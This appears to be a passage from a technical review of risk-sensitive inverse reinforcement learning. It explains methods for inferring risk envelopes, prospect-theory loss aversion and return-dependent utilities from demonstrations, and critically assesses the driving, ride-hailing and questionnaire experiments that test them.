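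The score also has a problem with cautious agents, because it measures performance by expected utility. If the time saved is worth 10 units, no policy has lower expected utility than keeping the gap, so the true reward gets no credit. A reward that includes a dislike of other cars makes the same driver look highly skilled and takes only a few extra bits to describe. Using the score would then repeat the mistake of the observer who assumed risk neutrality. Measuring performance by the worst case or by CVaR would correct this for this driver, but the learner would have to choose that measure before looking at the behaviour.

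## Inferring a risk measure when the possible disturbances are known

A learner can assume that the agent's attitude to uncertainty belongs to a broad family, without specifying the exact attitude in advance. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) assume only that the agent minimises some coherent risk measure of its cost. By the representation theorem, every such measure is the highest average cost over a set of distributions, called the risk envelope 𝒬, so the learner can identify the agent's risk measure by finding its 𝒬. Singh and colleagues later extended the method to agents that plan further ahead.

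The method applies when the agent faces a short list of possible disturbances, such as the manoeuvres that the car in front might make. The current state *x*, the agent's action *u* and the disturbance determine the next state by a known rule. Both the agent and the learner know the rule and the list, but the agent need not know how likely each disturbance is. Let *g*ⱼ(*x*, *u*) be the cost of action *u* if disturbance *j* occurs. The agent then chooses the *u* that minimises

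max over *q* in 𝒬 of Σ *q*ⱼ*g*ⱼ(*x*, *u*).

### What one action rules out

In the simplest case, the agent makes a single decision and the learner knows the costs. The learner starts with every distribution over the disturbances as its estimate of the envelope, and trims the estimate after each observed action:

1. It writes down the conditions for the action to be optimal. If no small change of action can lower the worst average cost, then for some mixture *v* of the agent's worst-case distributions, the slope of Σ *v*ⱼ*g*ⱼ with respect to *u* is zero at the observed action. If the action is already at a limit, such as full throttle, the slope may instead favour going beyond the limit.
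2. Among all the distributions that meet these conditions, it looks for the one that makes the observed action most expensive. The conditions and the cost are both linear in *v*, so this is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Call the highest cost *m*.
3. It keeps only the distributions under which the observed action costs at most *m* on average. These form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

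The cut never removes any of the true envelope. The search included the agent's own mixture *v*, so the agent's worst average cost is at most *m*, and no distribution in 𝒬 gives a higher average cost.

The coin example has only two outcomes, so a single number *q*, the probability of winning 10, describes each distribution. Suppose the agent can put any fraction *u* of the offer on the coin and take the rest as a sure amount. If the sure amount is 3, the average return is 3 + (10*q* − 3)*u*. The agent puts everything on the coin, so *u* is at its upper limit, and the conditions require only that the average return does not fall as *u* rises. This means *q* must be at least 0.3. The worst of these distributions is *q* = 0.3, where the coin returns 3 on average. The learner therefore deletes every distribution under which the coin returns less than 3 on average, which is every *q* below 0.3.

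When the sure amount is 4, the agent puts nothing on the coin. The conditions now hold for any *q* up to 0.4, but the chosen action returns 4 whatever *q* is, so the half-space contains every distribution and the learner deletes nothing. This choice shows that the envelope includes some *q* of 0.4 or less, but it doesn't rule out any other value. Together, the two choices show that the lowest probability in the envelope is between 0.3 and 0.4. But the algorithm stores only the cuts, so its estimate of the envelope runs from 0.3 to 1.

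The estimate therefore makes the agent look at least as cautious as it is. If the agent's lowest probability is 0.35, it would take the coin over a sure 3.2, but the learner values the coin at 3 and predicts that the agent will refuse it.

An observer can learn more when the agent's actions are finely graded. Suppose that putting a fraction *u* on the coin also costs a fee of *u*². Against a sure 3, an agent whose lowest probability is *q* = 0.35 now chooses *u* = 0.25, where the slope 10*q* − 3 − 2*u* is zero. No other *q* makes the slope zero at *u* = 0.25, so a single observation fixes the lower end of the envelope exactly.

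### Exact predictions from an inexact envelope

Singh and colleagues prove that with enough demonstrations the learner's predictions become exact. The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent always acts optimally.
- The observed states come arbitrarily close to every state in some convex, closed and bounded region.
- The cost under each disturbance is strictly convex in the action and continuous in the state.
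- For each disturbance and state, the actions that cost less than any given amount form a bounded set.

In the limit, the estimated envelope then gives the agent's action for every state in the region. The proof uses the fact that after each cut, the remaining distributions would have led to exactly the action observed in that state. Because of strict convexity, each state has only one best action, and nearby states have nearby best actions. Agreement on the observed states therefore extends to the states between them.

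The theorem is about actions, and the learner may never recover the envelope itself. If the agent only ever sees coins that pay on heads, the highest probability of heads in its envelope never affects its choices. The learner's estimate of the envelope will still include probabilities of heads up to 1, which causes no wrong predictions until someone offers the agent a coin that pays on tails. The learner will then value that coin at zero and predict that the agent would choose any sure gain over it.

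Singh and colleagues leave open whether the estimate converges when costs are not convex, although it still contains the true envelope. They also tested the algorithm on a random system with ten state variables, five control inputs and three disturbances. The estimate came close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations, and the prediction error had already dropped sharply after 10.

Convergence is sometimes slower. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran the algorithm 30 times on each of six such systems. In some runs the error fell slowly because many demonstrations repeated earlier cuts. They propose choosing the disturbances to avoid this.

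### When the costs are unknown too

To infer the cost as well, Singh and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of features, such as being too close to the car in front or too far behind it. The weights *c*ₕ are non-negative and sum to 1. Fixing the sum loses no generality, because multiplying all costs by a positive number does not change what a coherent agent does.

The optimality conditions now contain products *v*ⱼ*c*ₕ of two unknowns, which a linear program cannot handle. The method therefore treats each product as a single unknown *z*ⱼₕ and makes the cuts in the space of these products. The learner can predict actions from the result without separating the probabilities from the weights.

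It can also try to separate the probabilities from the weights. Suppose two disturbances have probabilities 0.35 and 0.65, and two features have weights 0.8 and 0.2. The products are 0.28 and 0.07 for the first disturbance, and 0.52 and 0.13 for the second. Adding up the products for each feature gives back its weight, and adding them up for each disturbance gives back its probability.

But the linear program also allows sets of numbers that are not products. For example, 0.35 and 0 for the first disturbance and 0.45 and 0.20 for the second have the same totals. An agent with these numbers would give the first disturbance a probability of 0.44 for one feature and 0 for the other. The estimate is therefore looser than with known costs. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the corners of the estimated set all give similar weights, and whether the numbers at each corner are close to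 products. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered tightly around the true ones.

Ratliff and Mazumdar object that the original method does not distinguish the reward from the model of decision-making. That is true of predictions made directly from the products, but the totals approximately separate the two.

The no-free-lunch theorem still applies, so the inference needs extra assumptions, which here come from the choice of features. The weights on penalties for closeness are non-negative, which rules out a driver who seeks collisions. Because the features depend only on positions, speeds and controls, they also rule out a driver whose only goal is to act exactly as it does.

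### Preparing and reacting

Driving involves many decisions, and the driver may plan for disturbances that never happen. In the model that both papers use, a new disturbance begins at regular intervals and stays constant until the next. The driver prepares before each change, for instance by dropping back, and then reacts to what the car in front does.

If the driver looks no further ahead than the current disturbance, reacting involves no uncertainty, so the driver's attitude to uncertainty does not affect the reaction. Majumdar and colleagues therefore learn the cost weights from the reactions alone, by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. They use these weights to compute how the driver would have reacted to the disturbances that did not occur. Once they have all the planned reactions, they can write down the optimality conditions for the preparation and cut the envelope as before.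 Chen and colleagues point out that the results depend heavily on how well the learner has recovered the costs, because only one planned reaction per interval is ever visible.

If the driver looks ahead to two disturbances, each unseen reaction depends on further unseen plans, and the optimality conditions become too hard to solve. Singh and colleagues therefore replace the cuts with a maximum-likelihood fit, in which the driver applies the same risk measure step by step at each disturbance. The fit has four parts:

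- The learner fixes the directions of the envelope's faces and lets the data decide how far to move each face inwards. In the driving study, the faces set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each of four manoeuvres, so eight numbers describe the envelope.
- It groups the driver's recorded control inputs into 15 typical courses of action for the first interval and 5 for the second. With four manoeuvres in each interval, this gives 15 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 1,200 possible courses of events.
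- Working backwards from the end, it computes a risk-adjusted cost for each course of action that the driver could start with.
- It assumes softmax choice, so the probability of a course of action is proportional to e^(−β × cost), and looks for the limits and cost weights that make the recorded choices most likely.

Refusals now count as evidence. In the coin example, the agent refuses the coin for a sure 4 with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(10*q* − 4))) and takes it over a sure 3 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(10*q* − 3))), where *q* is the lowest probability in its envelope. The likelihood of both choices is the product of these probabilities, which is highest at *q* = 0.35 whatever β is. But two noisy choices are weak evidence. With β = 1, the likelihood is 0.39 at *q* = 0.35 and 0.37 at *q* = 0.3.

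Using the likelihood also makes the inference less sensitive to mistakes. If the agent once takes the coin over a sure 4.5 by accident, the cutting algorithm permanently deletes every *q* below 0.45. If the agent later chooses a sure 4 over the coin, no remaining distribution satisfies the optimality conditions. Majumdar and colleagues list outliers and changes of policy among their unsolved problems. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles noise by updating the probabilities of a list of candidate risk measures. Its method roughly identifies the right one after about 100 choices, even if the agent picks the better option only 60% of the time.

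In exchange, Singh and colleagues lose the convergence theorem and the guarantee that the estimate contains the true envelope. The search can also stop at a local optimum. Because they fix both β and the sum of the weights, they have to assume how consistently the driver chooses.

### Two experiments with ten drivers

In Majumdar and colleagues' experiment, ten people used a joystick to follow a simulated car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds, the lead car's speed setting was drawn at random from five options. The car kept its normal speed 65% of the time and slowed sharply 2.5% of the time, less than once a minute on average. The participants knew the five settings but not their probabilities, and a timer counted down to each change. The learner fitted its model to one minute of driving and tested it on another.

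The most cautious driver dropped well back just before each change and closed up again afterwards, while others stayed close throughout. The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap between the cars better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten drivers, reducing the error by up to about 30%.

For the ninth driver, however, the risk-sensitive model's error was twice that of the risk-neutral model, at 11.6 against 5.6. The estimated envelope covered almost every possible distribution, so the model predicted extreme caution. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed more training data for this driver. This error cancels nearly all of the average gain. The mean error over the ten drivers is 5.85 for the risk-sensitive model and 5.96 for the risk-neutral one, but without the ninth driver the means would be 5.2 and 6.0.

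Singh and colleagues used a more realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and again recruited ten people. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car carried on as before, accelerated or braked (each with probability 0.3), or changed lanes (with probability 0.1). Its actions did not depend on the participant's. Each participant practised for about a minute, then drove for about a minute to provide data for training the model and about another minute to provide data for testing it.

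The comparison model also used softmax choice and looked two disturbances ahead, but it minimised the expected cost under the true probabilities. The table gives the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced the prediction error, averaged over the 51 test segments of 1.5 seconds each.

| Driver | Gap to the lead car | Relative forward speed | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
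| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 |
| Mean | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

The risk-sensitive model improved most on the risk-neutral model in predicting the gap for drivers 2, 9, 6 and 5, whom Singh and colleagues describe as more averse to risk or ambiguity. Driver 2 stayed about six car lengths behind on average. When the gap shrank to less than four, the risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model gave more probability to actions that would have closed the gap further. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver least accurately when the cars were five or six lengths apart and little was at stake. Driver 4 stayed about three lengths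 behind, and the two models did equally well, as expected for a driver who is close to risk-neutral.

### Caution, doubt or mistaken odds

Better predictions do not show that the model has correctly inferred the driver's attitude to risk. Singh and colleagues treat the two models as comparable at predicting sideways position because the errors were small, between 0.19 and 0.42 metres. But in percentage terms, these predictions improved as much as predictions of the gap, where they expected caution to matter most. The envelope may therefore reflect something besides the fear of a collision.

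Mistaken beliefs are one possible explanation for the risk-sensitive model's better fit. The participants did not know the probabilities, but the risk-neutral model assumes that they did. The risk-sensitive model would also better fit a risk-neutral driver who believed the wrong probabilities, like agent C, using an envelope that contains only that wrong distribution. Neither study tested a risk-neutral model with fitted probabilities, a test that would have distinguished mistaken beliefs from risk sensitivity.

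Driver 2's envelope suggests that beliefs do play a part. In this envelope, the probability of braking ranges from about 0.5 to 0.85, although the true probability is 0.3. An agent that is averse to known risks never values a gamble above its true average, so its envelope must contain the true distribution, which Driver 2's does not. If offered 10 units whenever the lead car braked, Driver 2 would value the bet at about 5, although it is worth 3 on average.

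Driver 5's envelope is harder to interpret as caution. It assigns braking a very low probability and allows almost any probability of acceleration, yet the driver often braked early. Singh and colleagues attribute this to doubt about the lead car's acceleration and a wish to keep a safe distance, but a lead car that accelerates away poses no danger to the car behind it.

Alternatively, the features may describe the driver's tastes badly, and the envelope may compensate for this. Singh and colleagues partly address this possibility. For driver 2, the two models arrived at similar cost weights but very different predictions, although the risk-neutral model could have put more weight on closeness if that had helped. Reweighting the chosen features therefore probably could not replace the envelope. The result is weaker evidence about features they left out, such as a large fixed penalty for any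 contact between the cars.

Even with the right features, the envelope does not separate risk from ambiguity. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can be interpreted either way, because they withheld the probabilities but gave participants time to form an impression of them. They regard a single model for both attitudes as an advantage, and note that Hey and co-workers found in 2010 that a similar worst-case model outperformed several others in single decisions. A single model is an advantage for predicting the same driver in the same conditions, but the distinction between risk and ambiguity becomes important if the driver later learns the true odds.

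The width of the envelope also depends on how much data the learner has. The cutting algorithm starts with every distribution, so a driver who has given it little information looks very uncertain, as the ninth joystick driver did. The maximum-likelihood version has a similar problem. Singh and colleagues say that driver 2's wide range for braking probably calls for more training data, so some of that driver's apparent uncertainty may come from the learner's limited data.

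The driver's doubt is also unlikely to stay constant. Chen and colleagues note that people adjust their view of the risks as they watch the disturbances, while the method assumes one fixed envelope throughout. They defend the assumption as a way to capture the attitude a person already has. This is reasonable for an experienced driver, but less so for someone who first encountered the lead car a minute ago.

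### What a shared list of disturbances leaves out

Here, every action has the same list of possible disturbances, and the agent cannot influence which one occurs. This looks much less general than a Markov decision process, in which each action can have its own possible outcomes and probabilities.

In principle, any finite MDP fits this form if the list is long enough. An agent that chooses between two coins needs four disturbances, because each one has to specify how both coins would land. With four actions that can each lead to ten states, the list needs 10⁴ = 10,000 entries for a single starting state. The envelope is then a set of distributions over these combinations, and the learner is very unlikely to be able to estimate it.

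When the list of disturbances is short, the restriction helps the learner. Every choice a driver makes, at any speed or distance, provides evidence about the same eight numbers, so a minute of driving is enough to learn something. If a robust agent had a separate uncertainty set for each state-action pair, the learner would have to estimate every one of those sets.

The restriction fits poorly when the agent's behaviour affects the disturbances. On a real road, a driver who follows too closely may cause the car in front to brake. Singh and colleagues call this kind of interaction the natural next extension. The model also requires the timing of disturbances to be known. Majumdar and colleagues expect that without their countdown timer, cautious drivers would keep a constant long gap instead of dropping back before each change.

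Translation invariance also prevents the model from representing the dependence on past rewards that Lazzati and Metelli describe. In the joystick experiment, the participants knew that their score accumulated, so a participant with a good score could have started driving more carefully to protect it.

In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) work in a general MDP, where each action can have its own transition probabilities, but they do not infer the agent's risk measure. They choose a CVaR level in advance and look for a policy with a low expected cost whose CVaR is no worse than the demonstrator's. Because the true cost is unknown, they train the policy against an adversary that searches for cost functions under which it compares badly with the demonstrator's. The resulting policy is at least as safe as the demonstrator's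 at that level, whether or not the demonstrator cared about CVaR.

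## Inferring utility and loss aversion in Markov decision processes

Two methods infer an agent's attitude to risk in general Markov decision processes, without relying on a short list of shared disturbances. Ratliff and Mazumdar estimate how strongly an agent reacts to gains and losses, and Lazzati and Metelli look for the agent's utility function of the total return. Both methods take the reward as known and infer only the attitude, although Lazzati and Metelli list Ratliff and Mazumdar's method among those that infer both.

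### An agent that learns from surprises

Ratliff and Mazumdar's agent reacts to the surprise in each outcome,

*y* = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

which researchers call the temporal-difference error. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent corrects its estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) by a fraction α of the surprise. This agent first passes the surprise through the value function *v* of prospect theory:

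*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*v*(*y*) − *v*₀].

The acceptance level *v*₀ is zero in all their experiments.

Suppose that *v* multiplies gains by 0.8 and losses by 1.2, and that the agent values a coin toss for 10 or nothing at 4. A win is 6 more than the agent expected and raises its estimate by 0.8 × 6α = 4.8α. A loss is 4 less than it expected and lowers the estimate by 1.2 × 4α = 4.8α. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the estimate settles around 4. Once the agent has learned the amount of a sure payment, there are no more surprises, and it values the payment in full. As in Lazzati and Metelli's model, the agent's attitude to risk has no effect when nothing is uncertain.

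The usual prospect-theory curve causes numerical trouble. With an exponent below 1, it becomes infinitely steep at the reference point, so a tiny surprise can cause a disproportionate correction. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore shift the curve slightly. With a reference point of zero and a small positive ε, their version is

- for gains, *v*(*y*) = *k*₊(*y* + ε)^ζ₊ − *k*₊ε^ζ₊
- for losses, *v*(*y*) = −*k*₋(ε − *y*)^ζ₋ + *k*₋ε^ζ₋

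The learning rule provably converges for this curve, whatever its weights and exponents, if the rewards are bounded and the correction steps shrink at a suitable rate. For an exponential curve, the proof covers only mild curvature.

### From recorded choices to the value function

The learner observes the agent's states and actions. It assumes softmax choice, with probabilities π(*a* | *s*) proportional to e^(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. The unknown parameters θ are the two weights and two exponents of *v*, and θ can also include γ and β. The learner searches for the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely.

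To improve a guess, it needs to know how the likelihood changes with θ. For one recorded action,

∂ log π(*a* | *s*)/∂θ = β[φ(*s*, *a*) − Σ π(*a′* | *s*) φ(*s*, *a′*)],

where φ = ∂*Q*/∂θ is the effect of a small change in θ on the worth of an action. The formula compares the effect on the chosen action with the average effect over all actions.

No explicit formula gives *Q* in terms of θ, but *Q* solves the equation E[*v*(*y*)] = *v*₀. Differentiating both sides gives

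E[ ∂*v*/∂θ + *v′*(*y*)(γφ(*s′*, *a*\*) − φ(*s*, *a*)) ] = 0,

where *a*\* is the best action in the next state. This equation has the same structure as the one for *Q*, with φ as the unknown, and repeated substitution solves it in the same way. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that it gives the correct derivative for almost every θ. Exceptions can occur where two actions tie for best.

This works for the coin. Let θ be the loss weight κ, so that *v* multiplies gains by 1 − κ and losses by 1 + κ. At κ = 0.2, the surprises are +6 and −4. Raising κ changes *v* at a rate of −6 for the win and −4 for the loss, or −5 on average. The slopes of *v* are 0.8 and 1.2, or 1 on average. There is no next state, so the equation reduces to −5 − φ = 0, and φ = −5. Differentiating the direct formula for the coin's worth, 5(1 − κ), with respect to κ gives the same result.

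If the alternative is a sure 4, the agent is now equally likely to choose either option. The slope of the log-likelihood is 2.5β each time it takes the 4, which pulls the estimate of κ up, and −2.5β each time it tosses the coin. The estimate therefore stays at 0.2 only if the agent chooses each option half the time.

The whole algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Compute *Q* for the current θ.
2. Compute φ from the differentiated equation.
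3. Combine φ with the recorded actions to get the slope of the log-likelihood.
4. Try a large step uphill, and shorten it until the likelihood improves enough.
5. Stop when the improvement becomes negligible.

The likelihood can have several peaks, so Ratliff and Mazumdar start from several random guesses and keep the best result.

Even the best result cannot determine all four parameters of *v*. When *v*₀ is zero, doubling both *k*₊ and *k*₋ doubles every value of *v* and leaves the solution of E[*v*(*y*)] = 0 unchanged, so only the ratio of the two weights, which measures loss aversion, can be inferred from behaviour.

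### Simulated walkers and simulated passengers

Ratliff and Mazumdar first tested the method on a grid world, where an agent walks from square to square. It moves in the direction it chooses 93% of the time and in each of the other seven directions 1% of the time. Two kinds of square end the walk, one worth +1 and the other −1. The remaining squares are worth +0.1 or −0.1. They simulated agents whose attitudes ranged from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse and produced five different routes. They gave the learner γ, β and 1,000 walks from each agent.

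Ratliff and Mazumdar measured the error as the total variation distance between the true and learned policies, which is the share of probability that the two assign to different actions. Its average over the grid was between 1.5% and 4.7% for the usual prospect-theory curve, between 1.0% and 1.3% for the shifted curve, and at most 0.22% for an exponential curve with a single parameter. The error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of walks, consistent with their theory. The theory applies to each state separately, so the learner has the least information about states that the agent rarely visits.

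In a harder test, the learner fitted a curve from the wrong family, an exponential, to 10,000 walks by an agent that followed prospect theory. The error was 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for the right family, but the fitted agent's most likely route still matched the true agent's. Predicting the route correctly is therefore weak evidence that the learner has the right model of the agent's attitude.

The second experiment concerns passengers who decide every few minutes whether to take a ride at the current price or wait. Waiting may bring a lower price, but it carries a penalty, and the passenger's satisfaction with the ride falls over time. A passenger who is still waiting at the deadline has to ride. Ratliff and Mazumdar took the fares, travel times and price changes from Uber data for Washington, D.C. The price changes were recorded in November 2016. For example, a price in the highest band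 had dropped to a lower band three minutes later 45% of the time.

The passengers and their satisfaction, however, were simulated. The learned policies were again close to the true ones, with average errors of about 1% for prospect-theory passengers. More loss-averse passengers were more likely to accept a ride. The direction of the effect of risk aversion is unclear, because the text says that it makes riding more likely and a figure caption says the opposite.

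These experiments show that the algorithm can recover the behaviour of agents that fit its assumptions. They provide no evidence that real passengers react to surprises in this way. With data on real passengers, the learner would also need an accurate estimate of how much satisfaction each passenger loses by waiting, a problem the simulation avoids. If the estimate were too high, the learner would infer the wrong attitude to price changes.

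### When past rewards matter

In Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, the amount a passenger has already spent that day doesn't affect their choices, whereas Lazzati and Metelli's agent can choose differently depending on the rewards it has already received.

One of their examples shows how much this can matter. The agent has already collected a reward of either 0 or 1, with equal probability. It then chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1 about 65% of the time and 0 otherwise. Its utility is 0 for a total of 0, 2.5 for 0.5, 2.6 for 1, 2.7 for 1.5 and 3.99 for 2. If the agent has 0, it should take the sure 0.5, which raises its utility to 2.5. If it has 1, the sure 0.5 raises its utility by only 0.1, so it should gamble. This plan has an expected utility of about 3.0, whereas any plan that ignores the earlier reward, even a randomised one, has an expected utility of 2.6. Lazzati and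 Metelli give the gap as 0.5 rather than 0.4, but the equation behind their figure has no real solution.

Planning with the running total *y* as part of the state is practical only if there are few possible totals, so Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a multiple of a small number ε₀. If a process has *S* states and *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1, at most about *H*/ε₀ different totals remain, and the enlarged process has about *SH*/ε₀ states. The learner then works backwards. At the last step, action *a* is worth *U*(*y* + *r*(*s*, *a*)). At earlier steps, its worth is

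*Q*(*s*, *y*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*, *y* + *r*(*s*, *a*)),

where *V* is the worth of the best action at the next step. If *U* never rises more steeply than a slope *L*, rounding changes the utility of a course of events by at most *LH*ε₀/2.

### Why one environment is not enough

The feasible set here contains every increasing utility under which the observed policy is optimal. Adding a constant to *U* or rescaling it changes nothing, so Lazzati and Metelli fix *U*(0) = 0 and *U*(*H*) = *H*. What remains is a set of conditions on the curve between these two points. In one example with *H* = 2, the agent picks the first of two actions:

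- The first leads to a total of 2 with probability 0.1, 1.5 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.4.
- The second leads to 1.5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2.

The only constraint this choice places on the curve is that *U*(1.5) ≤ ⅓*U*(2) + ⅔*U*(1), so the agent would give up a sure 1.5 for a gamble that pays 2 a third of the time and 1 otherwise.

Lazzati and Metelli consider three uses for an inferred utility: predicting the agent's behaviour elsewhere, imitating the agent, and judging other policies by the agent's standards. They prove in four propositions that knowing the agent's policy perfectly in one environment can be insufficient for any of these uses. Each proof constructs an environment with *H* = 2 and two utilities that fit the same behaviour.

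Utilities that fit the same choice can predict different choices when the probabilities change. The agent prefers a draw that is equally likely to give 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 to a coin toss between 0.25 and 0.75. This implies only that *U*(1) is at least *U*(0.25) + *U*(0.75), so the utilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 1 could be 0.01, 0.02 and 1.99, or they could be 0.01, 0.99 and 1.99. If a 30% chance of 1 replaces the coin toss, its expected utility is 0.597 in both cases, but that of the four-way draw is 0.505 in the first case and about 0.75 in the second. An agent with the first utility would therefore switch to the 30% chance, while an agent with the second would still choose the draw.

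Utility functions that explain the same behaviour can predict different choices when the rewards change. Suppose an agent prefers an even chance of 1 or nothing to an action that gives 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 1.5 with probability 0.1. Two utility functions that fit this choice both assign 0 to nothing, 0.1 to a reward of 0.5 and 1.5 to a reward of 1.5, but the first assigns 0.9 to a reward of 1 and the second assigns 0.8. Now suppose the choice is between an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 and a 90% chance of 1. The even chance has an expected utility of 0.8 under both functions, while the 90% chance has 0.81 under the first and 0.72 under the second. An agent with the first function would therefore choose the 90% chance, and an agent with the second would choose the even chance.

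**Imitation.** The agent takes a sure 0.5 rather than a 9% chance of 1. One utility function consistent with this choice makes the two options equally good, so an imitator that uses it may take the gamble. Another consistent utility function assigns 1.099 to 0.5 and 1.1 to 1, which makes the gamble worth only 0.099. Under this second function, the imitator loses 1 unit of utility on a scale from 0 to 2 by taking the gamble.

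An agent that can receive 0, 1 or 2 for certain chooses 2. Every increasing utility function is consistent with this choice, so the learner cannot tell whether the agent would assign a value of 0.1 or 1.1 to a policy that gets 1.

The utilities in these proofs are odd. In the first two, the agent seeks risk over part of the range. If the learner could assume that the agent never does so, *U* would have to be a straight line up to 1 in the first example, no utility would fit the second, and the gamble in the third would always be clearly worse than the sure amount. Only the fourth example would still work, because *U*(1) could be anywhere between 1 and 2.

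However, ordinary utility curves can leave the same kind of doubt, as power utility did in the choice between a sure 4 and the coin toss. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that behaviour in enough different environments would identify the utility.

### CATY-UL: testing a candidate utility

Real data make the problem harder, because the learner has only a finite number of recorded trajectories and may not know the transition probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli assume that it can sample the outcome of any action in any state, as with a simulator. They measure how badly a utility fits by its non-compatibility,

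*C*(*U*) = (highest possible expected utility) − (expected utility of the observed policy),

which is zero exactly when *U* is feasible. If the learner has watched the agent in *N* environments, it adds up the *N* values.

CATY-UL, short for "compatibility for utility learning", decides whether a given utility fits to within a tolerance Δ:

1. It samples every action in every state at every step equally often and estimates the transition probabilities.
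2. It rounds the utility to a list of values at the multiples of ε₀.
3. For each environment, it computes the return of every recorded trajectory. If a return falls between two multiples of ε₀, it divides the trajectory's weight between them, with more for the nearer one. The result is an estimate of how often the agent gets each return.
4. It multiplies these frequencies by the utilities of the returns, which estimates the agent's expected utility.
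5. It plans on the enlarged state space to find the highest possible expected utility.
6. It subtracts the agent's expected utility from the highest possible one, adds up the differences over the environments, and accepts the utility if the total is at most Δ.

With enough data, the test has a high probability of accepting utilities whose true total is below Δ − ε and rejecting those whose true total is above Δ + ε. It may accept or reject utilities whose true total is in between.

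### TRACTOR-UL: finding a utility that fits

TRACTOR-UL, the "extractor", searches for a single utility. It prepares the data as CATY-UL does, starts from any increasing curve, and then repeats these steps:

1. Plan the best policy for the current curve in each environment.
2. Simulate that policy and record how often it gets each return.
3. Lower the curve at returns that the simulated policy gets more often than the agent, and raise it at returns that the agent gets more often.
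4. Replace the result by the nearest curve that rises from 0 to *H*, never falls and is nowhere steeper than *L*.

The output is the average of all the curves along the way.

For example, suppose an agent takes a sure 4 over the coin toss for 10, and the search starts from a straight line with *U*(4) = 4 and *U*(10) = 10. The best policy for this curve is to toss the coin, which yields 0 or 10 with equal probability, while the agent always gets 4. The update therefore raises *U*(4) and lowers *U*(0) and *U*(10), but the last step restores both ends. A step size of 1 raises *U*(4) to 5, which makes the two options equally good, and a step size of 2 raises it to 6. Both curves are feasible, as is any with *U*(4) between 5 and 10, so the inferred utility depends partly on the search's settings, such as the step size.

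The search doesn't get stuck at a poor local optimum, as Ratliff and Mazumdar's can. For a fixed policy, expected utility is a weighted sum of the values of *U*. The highest expected utility is the maximum of these sums over all policies, so *C*(*U*) is a convex function of the values of *U* and every local minimum is global.

The table shows how much data suffices in each environment, leaving out constants and logarithms. *A* is the number of actions.

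| Task | Recorded trajectories | Sampled transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Test one utility with CATY-UL | *N*²*H*²/ε² | *N*²*SAH*⁴/ε² |
| Test many utilities, or run TRACTOR-UL | *N*⁴*H*⁴*L*²/ε⁴ | *N*²*S*²*AH*⁵/ε² |

TRACTOR-UL also needs about *N*⁴*H*⁴*L*²/ε⁴ rounds for its guarantee to hold. The number of recorded trajectories doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, because the learner needs only the frequency of each return the agent gets.

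Finding a utility takes far more trajectories than testing one. With one environment, five steps, *L* = 10 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give 100 trajectories for testing a single utility and a million for finding one. The search needs so many because its guarantee requires a very fine grid of returns, and the learner has to estimate a frequency for every point on it. These are worst-case figures, and Lazzati and Metelli ran the search for only 70 rounds in their experiments. On simulated problems with up to 1,000 states, the search needed more rounds when there were more environments, but not when there were more states or actions.

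### Fifteen members of a lab

Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 lab members what they would do in a game with four levels and five rounds. Players start at the second level. Staying put pays €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. A player can instead take double pay with a 1 in 5 chance of dropping a level, or try to climb, which pays nothing and has a 1 in 3 chance of success. The participants knew all the rules and probabilities. The questionnaire covered 33 situations, many of which differed only in how much the player had already won.

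Ten of the 15 participants chose different actions at the same level and in the same round, depending on how much they had already won. A model in which choices depend only on the level and the round cannot reproduce this behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli take this as evidence that their model describes people's behaviour better than existing models do.

The study shows that some people say they would take past winnings into account, but it can't show how common this is. Even if the 15 participants were a random sample of some population, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. They were also colleagues with enough technical background to understand the model, and they described their choices rather than playing the game. Asking about the same position with different winnings may itself have suggested to them that the winnings should matter.

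Careless answers could also have produced much of the result. About 30 of the 33 questions belong to groups within which only past winnings differ. A person who ignored past winnings but made a mistake on 1 answer in 20 would have almost a 4 in 5 chance of being inconsistent within at least one group. Repeating some questions would have shown how often people contradict themselves. It would also help to check whether participants became bolder as their winnings grew, as decreasing risk aversion predicts, or just changed their minds.

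Lazzati and Metelli also measured how well four utilities fit the participants' answers. For each utility, they computed how far the participant's expected utility fell short of the maximum possible, as a percentage of that maximum. The average shortfall was 28% for a linear utility, 13% for a square-root utility and 45% for a squared utility. It was 22% for the fourth utility, which came from a separate questionnaire in which each participant compared sure amounts with a chance of €5,000.

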